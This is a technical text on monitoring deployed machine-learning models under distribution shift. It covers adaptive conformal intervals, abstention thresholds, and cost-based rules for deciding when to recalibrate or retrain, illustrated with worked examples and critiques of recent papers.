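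Dynamic calibration curves can help decide when to update a model and which data to use. Davis, Greevy and colleagues proposed them in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (2020). The curve relates predicted risk to observed outcomes, and the system adjusts it slightly after each new patient. The distance between a predicted risk and the curve measures the current miscalibration. An adaptive window, similar to ADWIN, tracks this distance and drops older patients when the distance grows. The hospital can then recalibrate the model on the patients who remain. In simulations, most of these patients arrived after the drift began.

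### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, recalibrates after every label. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from split conformal prediction but let the miss rate used to set the interval change over time:

new level = old level + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here, "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A lower working level gives a wider interval. With a target of 0.1 and a step γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level has no trend if one outcome in ten is a miss.

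Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row would take the level to −0.008. Below zero, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome has to be a hit and the level rises again. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, whatever the data do. Since every miss and hit moves it by a known amount, the average miss rate can't stay far from the target. After T outcomes, the difference is at most

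(0.9 + γ) / (γT) = 91/T

This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies to average coverage over long periods. After 1,000 hours, average coverage can still differ from the target by up to 9.1 percentage points, and this limit takes about 9,100 hours, just over a year, to fall to one point. Intervals can also meet the guarantee without being useful. A method that gave an infinite interval nine times in ten and an empty one the tenth time would have 90% coverage.

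Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of daily volatility for 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. They show four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Both methods refitted the forecasting model every day, so the difference came from ACI adjusting the level.

A small step size makes the intervals adapt slowly, and a large one makes them jump between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address this sensitivity to step size, such as DtACI, which tunes the step as data arrive.

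### Monitoring a model with adaptive intervals

ACI restores coverage after a shift, so coverage soon stops showing the change. The next table gives values for the heat network when the standard deviation of its errors grows from 1 to 1.5 MW. We calculated them without chance variation, for intervals based on absolute residuals.

| | Before the shift | Just after | Level has adapted | Only new errors in the calibration window |
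|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 73% | 90% | 90% |
| Working level | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| Interval width, MW | 3.29 | 3.29 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

With a step of 0.01 and a calibration window that still contains only old errors, coverage takes about 100 labelled hours to recover to 88%. After that, engineers have to watch the working level and the width. A fall in the level from 0.10 to 0.02 means there have been exactly eight more misses than a one-in-ten rate would produce. The level also fluctuates in normal operation, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 if misses are independent, so small dips don't warrant an alarm.

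If the calibration window moves forward, the level signals the shift only temporarily. It returns to 0.10 once new errors have replaced the old ones, and after that only the width shows the shift. Engineers should therefore compare the width with its value in a fixed reference window.

A fixed calibration window causes a different problem. After the insulation campaign, an interval centred on the old forecast has to extend 4.28 MW either way to cover 90% of outcomes. Only about one in 50,000 of the old errors was that large, so a sample of a few thousand would probably include none. ACI would then alternate between intervals that are too narrow and infinite ones. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) argues for calibrating on the most recent data.

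How the interval width changes over time may also suggest the kind of shift. In the experiments in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), the width rose sharply and then gradually fell after a change in the average error, while a change in the variance produced a lasting plateau. The fall depends on the method adjusting to the new average error. With absolute residuals around a frozen forecast, as in the heat example, a constant bias would keep the intervals wide.

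Coverage can also be good on average but poor at certain hours of the day. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, applied ACI to household electricity demand with a simple seasonal forecast. Coverage at a given hour differed from 90% by 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. Giving more weight to past errors from similar hours reduced the difference to 3.2 points. They also found that a shortfall in recent coverage detected sudden breaks better than their method's drift score did. With ACI, this shortfall disappears as the intervals adapt, so recent coverage needs to be measured over a short window.

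### Abstaining on difficult inputs

If only some inputs cause problems, the model can abstain on those and keep answering the others. Abstaining requires a score that separates likely errors from correct answers, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score doesn't always do this.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Their October 2026 system predicts errors from the entropy, the top probability, its lead over the next option and the number of options, along with checks on the answer's format and consistency. It sets the abstention threshold in three steps:

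1. Order the candidate thresholds from strict to permissive.
2. On held-out labelled data, compute an upper 90% confidence bound on the error rate among answered inputs.
3. Move to the next threshold while the bound stays below the target, and use the last one that passes.

If new inputs are exchangeable with the labelled data, the error rate stays below the target with at least 90% probability. This guarantee does not cover unfamiliar shifts, so the team tested the thresholds on nine shifted datasets with three training runs each. The table shows results for a target error rate of 10%. The learned score here uses only the entropy, the top probability, its lead over the second-highest, and the number of options.

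| Rule for answering | Model size | Inputs answered | Error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.6 billion parameters | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Learned score | 0.6 billion | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal set with one class | 0.6 billion | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Top probability | 4 billion | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score | 4 billion | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
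| Conformal set with one class | 4 billion | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

The conformal sets did worst on error rate, partly because they guarantee coverage over all inputs rather than accuracy on the inputs whose set contains only one class.

A score based only on distance from the training data separated errors from correct answers about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. Adding distance to the other features increased the number of tests above the target across the three targets the team tried.

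*SHIFT-JEV* also switches to a stricter threshold after a drift alarm. On exam questions, the switch reduced the share of simulated streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer messages that often matched none of the options, the switch increased that share from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

Abstention is also impractical when the system refuses most inputs. With a target of 5%, the complete system refused every shifted input with the smaller model and almost every one with the larger, which is the only reason it rarely exceeded the target. If most inputs go to a person, the model needs re-learning or the company has to do without it.

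### Re-learning when intervals become too wide

After the insulation campaign, ACI can restore 90% coverage by widening the heat network's intervals from 3.3 to about 8.6 MW, but intervals that wide would be of little use for scheduling boilers. Subtracting 3 MW from every forecast would help at first, but insulation saves more heat on cold days than on mild ones, so the model has to learn the new relation between weather and demand.

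*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) compares recalibration with and without re-learning in simulations with drifting means or variances. All versions recalibrated their intervals as data arrived. A model that also kept learning had the narrowest intervals in all four settings, with coverage near the target. Its intervals were too wide at first because it had been trained on little data.

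*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) tested retraining on five years of factory data that included changes in raw materials. Retraining more often, up to once every five batches, brought interval coverage closer to 90% under both sudden and gradual drift. Each retraining probably renewed the conformal calibration too, so part of the improvement may come from recalibration.

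Re-learning can also make a model worse on cases it used to handle well. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model may lose what it learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients, which affects similar patients in the future. Engineers therefore need to test each update on both old and new data. They also have to reset the conformal thresholds, for example by calibration replay.

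### DriftGuard: selecting data for an update

Two unrelated systems are called DriftGuard. The one described earlier monitors supply-chain forecasts. The other *DriftGuard*, by Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), moderates toxic comments and updates its classifier when any one monitor crosses a threshold. It tracks five kinds of change:

- the distribution of character sequences in the text
- attacks on people's identity
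- predictive entropy
- the amount of toxicity the model predicts
- the share of all comments that are toxic but missed

After an alarm, the system trains a small set of added weights on 800 recent labelled comments. The target mix is 60% toxic comments the model is likely to miss, 25% harmless ones it is likely to flag, and 15% uncertain cases. Xin and colleagues compared this selection with a random sample with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

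| Test data | Update | Toxic comments found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments from the same source | None | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| | Random sample | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| | Selected sample | 87.8% | 83.3% |
| Hate speech chosen to be difficult | None | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| | Random sample | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| | Selected sample | 85.2% | 60.1% |

Part of the improvement may come from recalibration. The researchers set the updated models' decision thresholds on new data but kept the original model's threshold from the old data. They didn't test the original model with a new threshold, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new weights.

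The comparison with random sampling is also inconsistent. On the later comments, the model updated on a random sample reportedly found a smaller share of the toxic comments than the model updated on a selected sample, yet missed fewer of them (5.0% against 6.1% of all comments), which is impossible if both were tested on the same set.

On the later comments, the label-free monitors (entropy, text drift and predicted toxicity) all stayed below their thresholds. Only the monitors that used human annotations, for identity attacks and missed toxic comments, triggered the update. Xin and colleagues didn't test the alarm on unshifted data, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

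### SHIFT-JEV: accepting an update only if it helps

*SHIFT-JEV* separates the alarm from the decision to update. One of its monitors compares how often the model predicted each option in the last 50 inputs with how often it does so in normal operation. This monitor detected 95% of strong changes in the class mix with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, while monitors based on confidence or input distance detected at most 1%. The class-mix monitor raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of normal streams, compared with a target of 5%.

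Such an alarm isn't a reason to re-learn. Saeed and colleagues report that the change in class mix didn't reduce accuracy. (They compared accuracy on news topics with the average for four tasks, and the news topics were easier, so the comparison could miss a small loss.)

When labelled data from new conditions arrive, the system trains a candidate update on them and on stored examples from earlier conditions. It accepts the candidate only if

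1. the candidate beats the current model on 80 held-out new inputs, with p < 0.10 in a one-sided sign test, and
2. accuracy on old data falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

The system tests two candidates, one from halfway through training and one from the end, so the chance of accepting at least one when neither helps can reach 20%.

The team tested the procedure on four stages of data, one of which contained no shift. With the smaller model, the procedure rejected the needless update in all three runs and accepted the other three updates. Final accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. Most of the gain came from the training procedure. Removing the stored examples lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while accepting every update lowered it by only 1.2.

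With the larger model, the rule was too strict. It rejected an update that improved accuracy on financial tweets by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 inputs were too few to confirm the gain. The system's final accuracy was 79.9%, slightly below the other methods' 80.3% to 81.2%.

An earlier version updated the model only if its accuracy had fallen. It never adapted to one set of customer messages, although an update improved accuracy on them by 17 to 26 points. Re-learning can therefore help even when accuracy hasn't fallen.

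Recalibration after the updates was less reliable. The team set new abstention thresholds with 160 labelled inputs for each kind of data. The smaller model then answered only about 5 of 400 financial tweets and got 2 wrong.

### US rules on planned updates to medical models

In the United States, a manufacturer may have to submit a medical device for review again after changing its model. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the manufacturer has described in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan include

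- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing submission. If it authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new submission for each one. The final guidance, from August 2025, explains when a change still requires a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

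For example, a plan might allow the manufacturer to refit a hospital model's calibration intercept every quarter, using the latest 2,000 patients. It would specify the data, the test the new version must pass and the effect on patients if the correction were wrong. A plan limited to this change wouldn't cover retraining with additional predictors, so the manufacturer has to decide before the first alarm which responses it may need.

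The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025, in which Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI-enabled devices did not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

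## Deciding when re-learning is worth its cost

Even when re-learning is the right response to a shift, doing it immediately may not be worthwhile. An ageing model's errors do more damage each day, but every update costs money for computing, labels and staff time, and the new model may turn out worse than the old one.

### The simplest schedule

Suppose each re-learning costs 800 euros and fully restores the model. Each day of ageing then adds 4 euros to the daily cost of errors. Over an interval of T days, the extra errors cost about 4T²/2 = 2T² euros, so the average daily cost is

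800/T + 2T

This is lowest when the two terms are equal:

T = √(2 × 800 / 4) = 20 days

| Days between updates | Re-learning, euros per day | Extra errors, euros per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A rough estimate of the costs is good enough. If engineers estimate the cost of re-learning at four times its true value, they will wait 40 days instead of 20, which raises the average cost by only 25%.

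### When an alarm beats the schedule

If a model ages steadily, an alarm adds nothing to the schedule. It becomes useful when harmful shifts are sudden and unpredictable. Suppose a shift adds 400 euros a day to the cost of errors until the next re-learning, and shifts occur at random, 100 days apart on average. The expected daily cost still grows by 4 euros a day, so the 20-day schedule still costs 80 euros a day. Re-learning only after alarms costs roughly

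(800 + 400 × days until the alarm) / 100 + 800 / (days between false alarms)

This comes to 36 euros a day with a delay of 5 days and a false alarm every 100 days. It rises to 84 euros if the delay is 15 days and false alarms come every 50 days, which makes the schedule cheaper. Late labels raise the cost of both policies by about the same amount, because neither can retrain the model on outcomes that haven't arrived.

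In experiments, retraining on a fixed schedule has often worked better than waiting for a drift alarm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, simulated a linear classifier with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took over. One policy retrained at regular intervals, and two others retrained after an alarm, one using a threshold on the recent error rate and the other using ADWIN. When the classifier was not updated between retrainings, the schedule beat both alarms by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy after abrupt or gradual drift on synthetic data. The alarms did better only when the data alternated between two states.

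A poor threshold partly explains this result. Dasari set the alarm at an error rate of 27% over the last 200 predictions, when the normal rate was 23.8%. The standard error over 200 predictions is about 3 points, so chance alone would often push the rate past the threshold. The error-rate policy used up most of its retrainings before the drift began.

ADWIN could waste retrainings too. In a set of card transactions, only 3.5% were fraudulent. This imbalance made the errors so volatile that, in 51 of 54 configurations, ADWIN used up its retrainings on false alarms before the drift. An alarm based on the inputs could also have triggered unnecessary retrainings there, because 190 of 428 input features changed significantly between the two halves of the data but accuracy didn't consistently fall. Slow deployment also causes waste. If engineers schedule a retraining every 500 steps but need 520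 steps to train and deploy a model, every second retraining can't start on time.

When the classifier also updated itself after every labelled example, no retraining policy differed from never retraining by a practically significant margin, though labels arrived immediately in these simulations.

A preregistered test in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also found that a monitoring loop didn't beat periodic retraining. The loop reacted late to harmful drift, and the policies that handled such drift best only moved a decision threshold. On streams without drift, however, the loop never retrained, while the schedule retrained three times, so the loop cost less there when retraining was expensive.

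*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* assigns a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration. Over nine years, retraining every year cost 45 units and gave an average AUC of 0.661, while acting only on alarms cost 12 units and gave 0.641. (The paper attributes the 12 units to one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost 7 at those prices.) These figures leave out the cost of errors, so we can't tell from them whether the saving was worth the lower AUC.

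The fairest way to judge a retraining method is to compare it with a schedule that retrains the model the same number of times, because then only the timing differs. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned policy beat such a schedule when labels were delayed. In the earlier experiment by Winter and colleagues, uncertainty alarms beat such a schedule on only three of seven streams.

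### CARA and the cost matrix

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, put the cost of keeping a model and the cost of retraining it into one matrix. They call the cost of keeping it staleness:

staleness = weighted error on current data − weighted error on the model's training data

Labelled examples get more weight if they resemble the inputs users currently want predictions for. For example, an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions doesn't need a new model when studio flat prices change.

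The subtraction removes errors that retraining couldn't fix. If customers start asking about houses that are hard to value, the agency's model makes more errors. But if house prices haven't changed, a new model would do no better. A shift can therefore be harmful without justifying re-learning.

The retraining cost has to be in the same unit. If an operator considers 5 seconds of training as bad as 150 wrong predictions, the retraining cost is 150. The next table is a small hypothetical matrix with a retraining cost of 5.

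| Model trained on | Batch 0 | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Batch 1 | – | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Batch 2 | – | – | 5 | 1 |
| Batch 3 | – | – | – | 5 |

Each row shows the costs of one model over successive batches. The diagonal holds retraining costs, and the cells to its right hold staleness costs. Keeping the model from batch 0 throughout costs 5 + 1 + 4 + 6 = 16. Retraining once, at batch 2, costs 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12, which is the cheapest plan.

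Finding the optimal plan requires the whole matrix, but in deployment the later columns are still unknown. The Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) therefore tunes a simple rule on past batches. One version retrains when staleness exceeds a threshold, another when accumulated staleness exceeds one, and a third at a fixed interval.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tuned these rules on the first 25 of 100 batches, using random forests as the models. They compared CARA with ADWIN, DDM and an untuned rule that retrains when current staleness exceeds the retraining cost. The table shows how much more each policy cost than the lowest-cost plan, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

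| Policy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, accumulated staleness | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Untuned rule | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |

The untuned rule did almost as well as CARA's threshold, so most of the benefit came from considering the retraining cost at all.

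These percentages favour CARA because they measure cost with CARA's own staleness estimate rather than with actual errors. The paper's abstract claims better accuracy than the drift detectors, but ADWIN's average accuracy was higher than that of every CARA version on all three datasets. On forest cover, ADWIN reached 80% with 43 retrainings, while the CARA versions reached 66% to 70% with 17 or 18.

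### UPF: forecasting the benefit of a new model

CARA's threshold responds to how stale the current model is now. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast the errors of the current model and of models that don't exist yet. They minimize

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

α = cost of retraining / (cost of one error × predictions per period)

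If retraining costs 800 euros, an error costs 2 euros and the model makes 1,000 predictions per period, α is 0.4. A retraining that lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points then pays for itself after eight periods.

Engineers can sometimes rule out retraining with a short calculation. Suppose training a model one period later changes its error rate on the same data by at most L. Over eight periods, retraining once in period 4 can reduce the error rate by at most 4L in each of the five remaining periods, or 20L in total, and choosing another period can't raise that limit. If L is one percentage point, the largest possible total reduction is 0.2, so retraining isn't worthwhile if α, the total reduction needed to justify it, is 0.4.

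Regol and colleagues give T − √(α/L) as the largest number of retrainings worth doing over T periods, but this limit can be too low when T is small. With T = 2, L = 0.1 and α = 0.15, the formula gives 0.78, which would rule out even one retraining. But suppose the original model has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two periods, and retraining in period 1 reduces them to 0% and 10%. The total cost then falls from 0.30 to 0.25, even with α added for the retraining.

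Their method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster or UPF, has five steps:

1. Test each past model on the data from its own period and from every later one.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and measures of input shift.
3. Turn each prediction into a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, to express its uncertainty.
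4. Simulate the total future cost with and without retraining now.
5. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

The high percentile makes the decision depend less on optimistic forecasts. After each period, UPF adds the newly observed error rates and refits the regression.

The team compared UPF with three drift detectors, each at two sensitivity settings, the three versions of CARA, and the best schedule in hindsight. The table shows the results for electricity prices.

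| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| Best in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN ignores the cost of retraining, so it retrains equally often at both cost levels. UPF adjusts to the cost, but when the cost is low, it retrains less than half as often as would be best.

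Across the full range of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's lead over the next-best policy was under 0.5% on three datasets but 18% on wildlife photographs. The photograph test was the only one with deep networks, and it had just three trials. Each new model in that test could use a different pretrained architecture, so the differences between successive models reflect the choice of architecture as well as ageing.

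UPF can only project patterns from earlier periods. If the heat company had never seen an insulation campaign, its past error rates would give no reason to expect one.

### Retraining every five batches in a factory

When retraining takes very few resources, a frequent schedule may be hard to improve on. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* uses random forests to predict a quality measure of a finished chemical product. Its data are records of about 1,200 batches, made over five years at three or four batches a week. During that time, a supplier moved production of one raw material to another site.

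The researchers, all employed by Merck, retrained the models every 5 batches (about ten days at this production rate), every 100 batches (about seven months) or never. They divided each error by the width of the product's control limits, the range the factory accepts, and called a prediction poor if its error exceeded half that width.

Retraining every 5 batches worked best after both sudden and gradual changes, while retraining every 100 brought little improvement. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the paper reports about 80% fewer out-of-range predictions in one comparison but only 25–30% fewer poor predictions after the sudden change in another. Under gradual drift, retraining every 100 batches on a fixed window of the latest 100 sometimes produced more large errors than never retraining.

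In their discussion, the researchers propose interval coverage as a measure of the model's health, with the nominal 90% as a natural alarm level, but the experiment didn't test it as a trigger. Detecting a fall from 90% to 73% takes about 25 labels by the sample-size formula used earlier. The factory would need seven weeks to collect them, enough time for five scheduled retrainings.

The study concludes that alarms could offer practically no improvement, because more frequent retraining kept helping up to the highest frequency tested. This argument about accuracy is reasonable when retraining costs almost nothing. But the study assigns no cost to retraining, so it can't show whether alarms could achieve similar accuracy with fewer updates.

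### Entropy-triggered retraining

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, tests a trigger that needs no labels, although retraining still does. The "entropy" here is not predictive entropy. It is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the distribution of recent inputs and a reference distribution:

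D = average of [ln p_recent(x) − ln p_reference(x)] over recent inputs

The trigger compares D with its moving average, in which the weight of an old value halves every 50 steps. If D is more than two standard deviations above that average, the system retrains a logistic regression and replaces the reference distribution. Shikhman compares this policy with retraining at every step. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

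| Data | Loss, retraining every step | Loss, entropy trigger | Retrainings, relative to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic drift | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| US stock market | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

The trigger came close to the loss of constant retraining with 15% of the updates on the synthetic data and 2% on the stock market data. The stock market result means little, because both losses there are higher than 0.693, the loss from giving every outcome a probability of 50%. Neither version had learned to predict the market, so updating the model less often could hardly make its predictions worse.

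The trigger may also respond mostly to noise. If D fluctuated as independent Gaussian noise, it would exceed two standard deviations about 2.3% of the time, close to the retraining rates on all three real datasets. A fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings would show whether the timing helped, but Shikhman doesn't include one. The results table also omits the loss without retraining, which would show whether updates were needed.

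On the heartbeat data, the loss was 2.5 times as high as with constant retraining. Shikhman attributes this to changes in the relation between features and diagnoses that barely showed in the overall distribution of inputs. The very small number of updates may also have contributed.

### Drift-to-action controllers

A controller can compare re-learning with cheaper responses instead of treating every alarm as a reason to retrain. In March 2026, Lamaakal and colleagues proposed Drift2Act, which assigns a cost to each possible action:

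| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Request one label | 0.05 |
| Recalibrate | 0.2 |
| Abstain or hand over to a person | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1 |
| Return to an earlier model | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12 |

The controller uses changes in the network's features, predictive entropy and calibration error to estimate the probabilities of no drift, covariate shift, concept drift and a shift in one subgroup. It then compares each action's expected benefit under these possibilities with its cost.

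A separate check limits the risk. The controller requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper bound on the current error rate:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + margin for chance

If the bound is at or below a limit (20% in the experiments), the controller chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting and requesting labels. If the bound is higher, the system abstains and schedules either a return to an earlier model or a retraining. A minimum wait between retrainings prevents a series of alarms from triggering one retraining after another.

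The table shows results for tissue slides from a sequence of hospitals, with labels delayed by 50 steps.

| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the risk bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The risk bound removed the remaining violations and raised the cost by about 6 units. The controller also beat scheduled retraining on a set of drawings and photographs, where it had 1 violation and a cost of 29.8, compared with 14 violations and a cost of 45.0 for scheduled retraining.

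The comparison covers only one retraining schedule per dataset, and a schedule with fewer retrainings might have been cheaper. The main results also omit how often each system abstained, so part of the safety may come from answering fewer inputs.

Checking the risk can be expensive. Suppose the sample's error rate is 12% and the limit is 20%. With the simplest margin given earlier and a 5% chance of failure, the controller needs about 234 labels to show that the model's error rate is below the limit. Those labels cost 11.7 units, almost as much as retraining, and a bound that holds at every time step needs even more labels.

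### Waiting for enough new data

The day after a shift, there is too little new data to learn from. A model trained on a few days of data may fit noise, but waiting for more leaves the old model in use.

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that estimates when the data are sufficient without training the actual model. It applies to time series in which similar states tend to lead to similar next states. After an alarm, the test repeats these steps with each new observation:

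1. Predict the newest observation from the one before it, using a simple regression on the other data since the alarm.
2. Repeat the prediction several times, each time giving more weight to the most similar past states.
3. Add each prediction error to a running total for that weighting.
4. Start re-learning once the totals don't rise as the weighting becomes more selective, provided enough similar states are available.

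If closer matches give better predictions, the new data probably cover the system's behaviour well enough to learn from. On four datasets and with three kinds of model, including a Transformer, CALIPER matched or beat re-learning on the best fixed amount of data. It assumes a sudden shift, and it wouldn't suit predictions about separate customers, whose records don't follow from one another.

A simpler guide is a learning curve from past data, which shows how accuracy grows with the size of the training set. In the semiconductor study, the curve flattened at about 100 batches, or seven months of production. With retraining every five batches on a window of 100, the first update after a supplier change includes at most five batches produced since the change, so the model adapts in small steps.

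### Testing the new model against the old one

A rise in the deployed model's errors doesn't show that a new model would make fewer. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends frequently retraining a small "shadow" model and comparing it with the deployed one on fresh data. If the shadow model predicts better, retraining the deployed model is likely to help. If both have become worse, the outcomes may have become harder to predict.

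The paper derives the re-learning threshold from each application's costs instead of using one drift threshold for all of them. For example, if re-learning costs 800 euros and keeping an outdated model until the next review costs 4,000, re-learning is cheaper on average when the probability of a real shift exceeds 20%. Engineers can check this rule by replaying data from past disruptions and quiet periods.

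Once a team has trained a full candidate model, the training cost is spent, and the team only has to decide whether the model's expected benefit exceeds the cost and risk of deploying it. The team should test the old and new models on the same held-out inputs, so that differences in difficulty affect both equally. Suppose the old model is 78% accurate and the new one 82%, with only the new model right on 7% of inputs and only the old one right on 3%. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power then needs about 380 labelled inputs if the models share them, but about 1,230 per model if each is tested on different inputs. This helps explain why the 80 inputs in *SHIFT-JEV* were too few to confirm a useful update.

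Engineers should also keep the old model. Drift2Act sets the cost of returning to an earlier model at one eighth the cost of retraining.

### Resetting the monitor

A new model produces different residuals and confidence values, so the old reference window and thresholds no longer apply. As in split conformal prediction, the new reference scores must come from held-out data, or normal errors will soon trigger an alarm. If the heat company wants 99 reference scores, it must hold out just over four days of hourly readings from after the shift, and more if the errors are correlated.

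Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm, so engineers who want to limit the probability of one across the whole deployment have to divide that limit among the updates.

Resetting the reference window after every update can hide a slow decline in accuracy. Suppose each new model is one percentage point less accurate than the last, and the monitor raises an alarm only when accuracy falls more than five points below the latest reference window. After ten updates, accuracy has fallen by ten points without an alarm. A fixed limit on the error rate would catch this.
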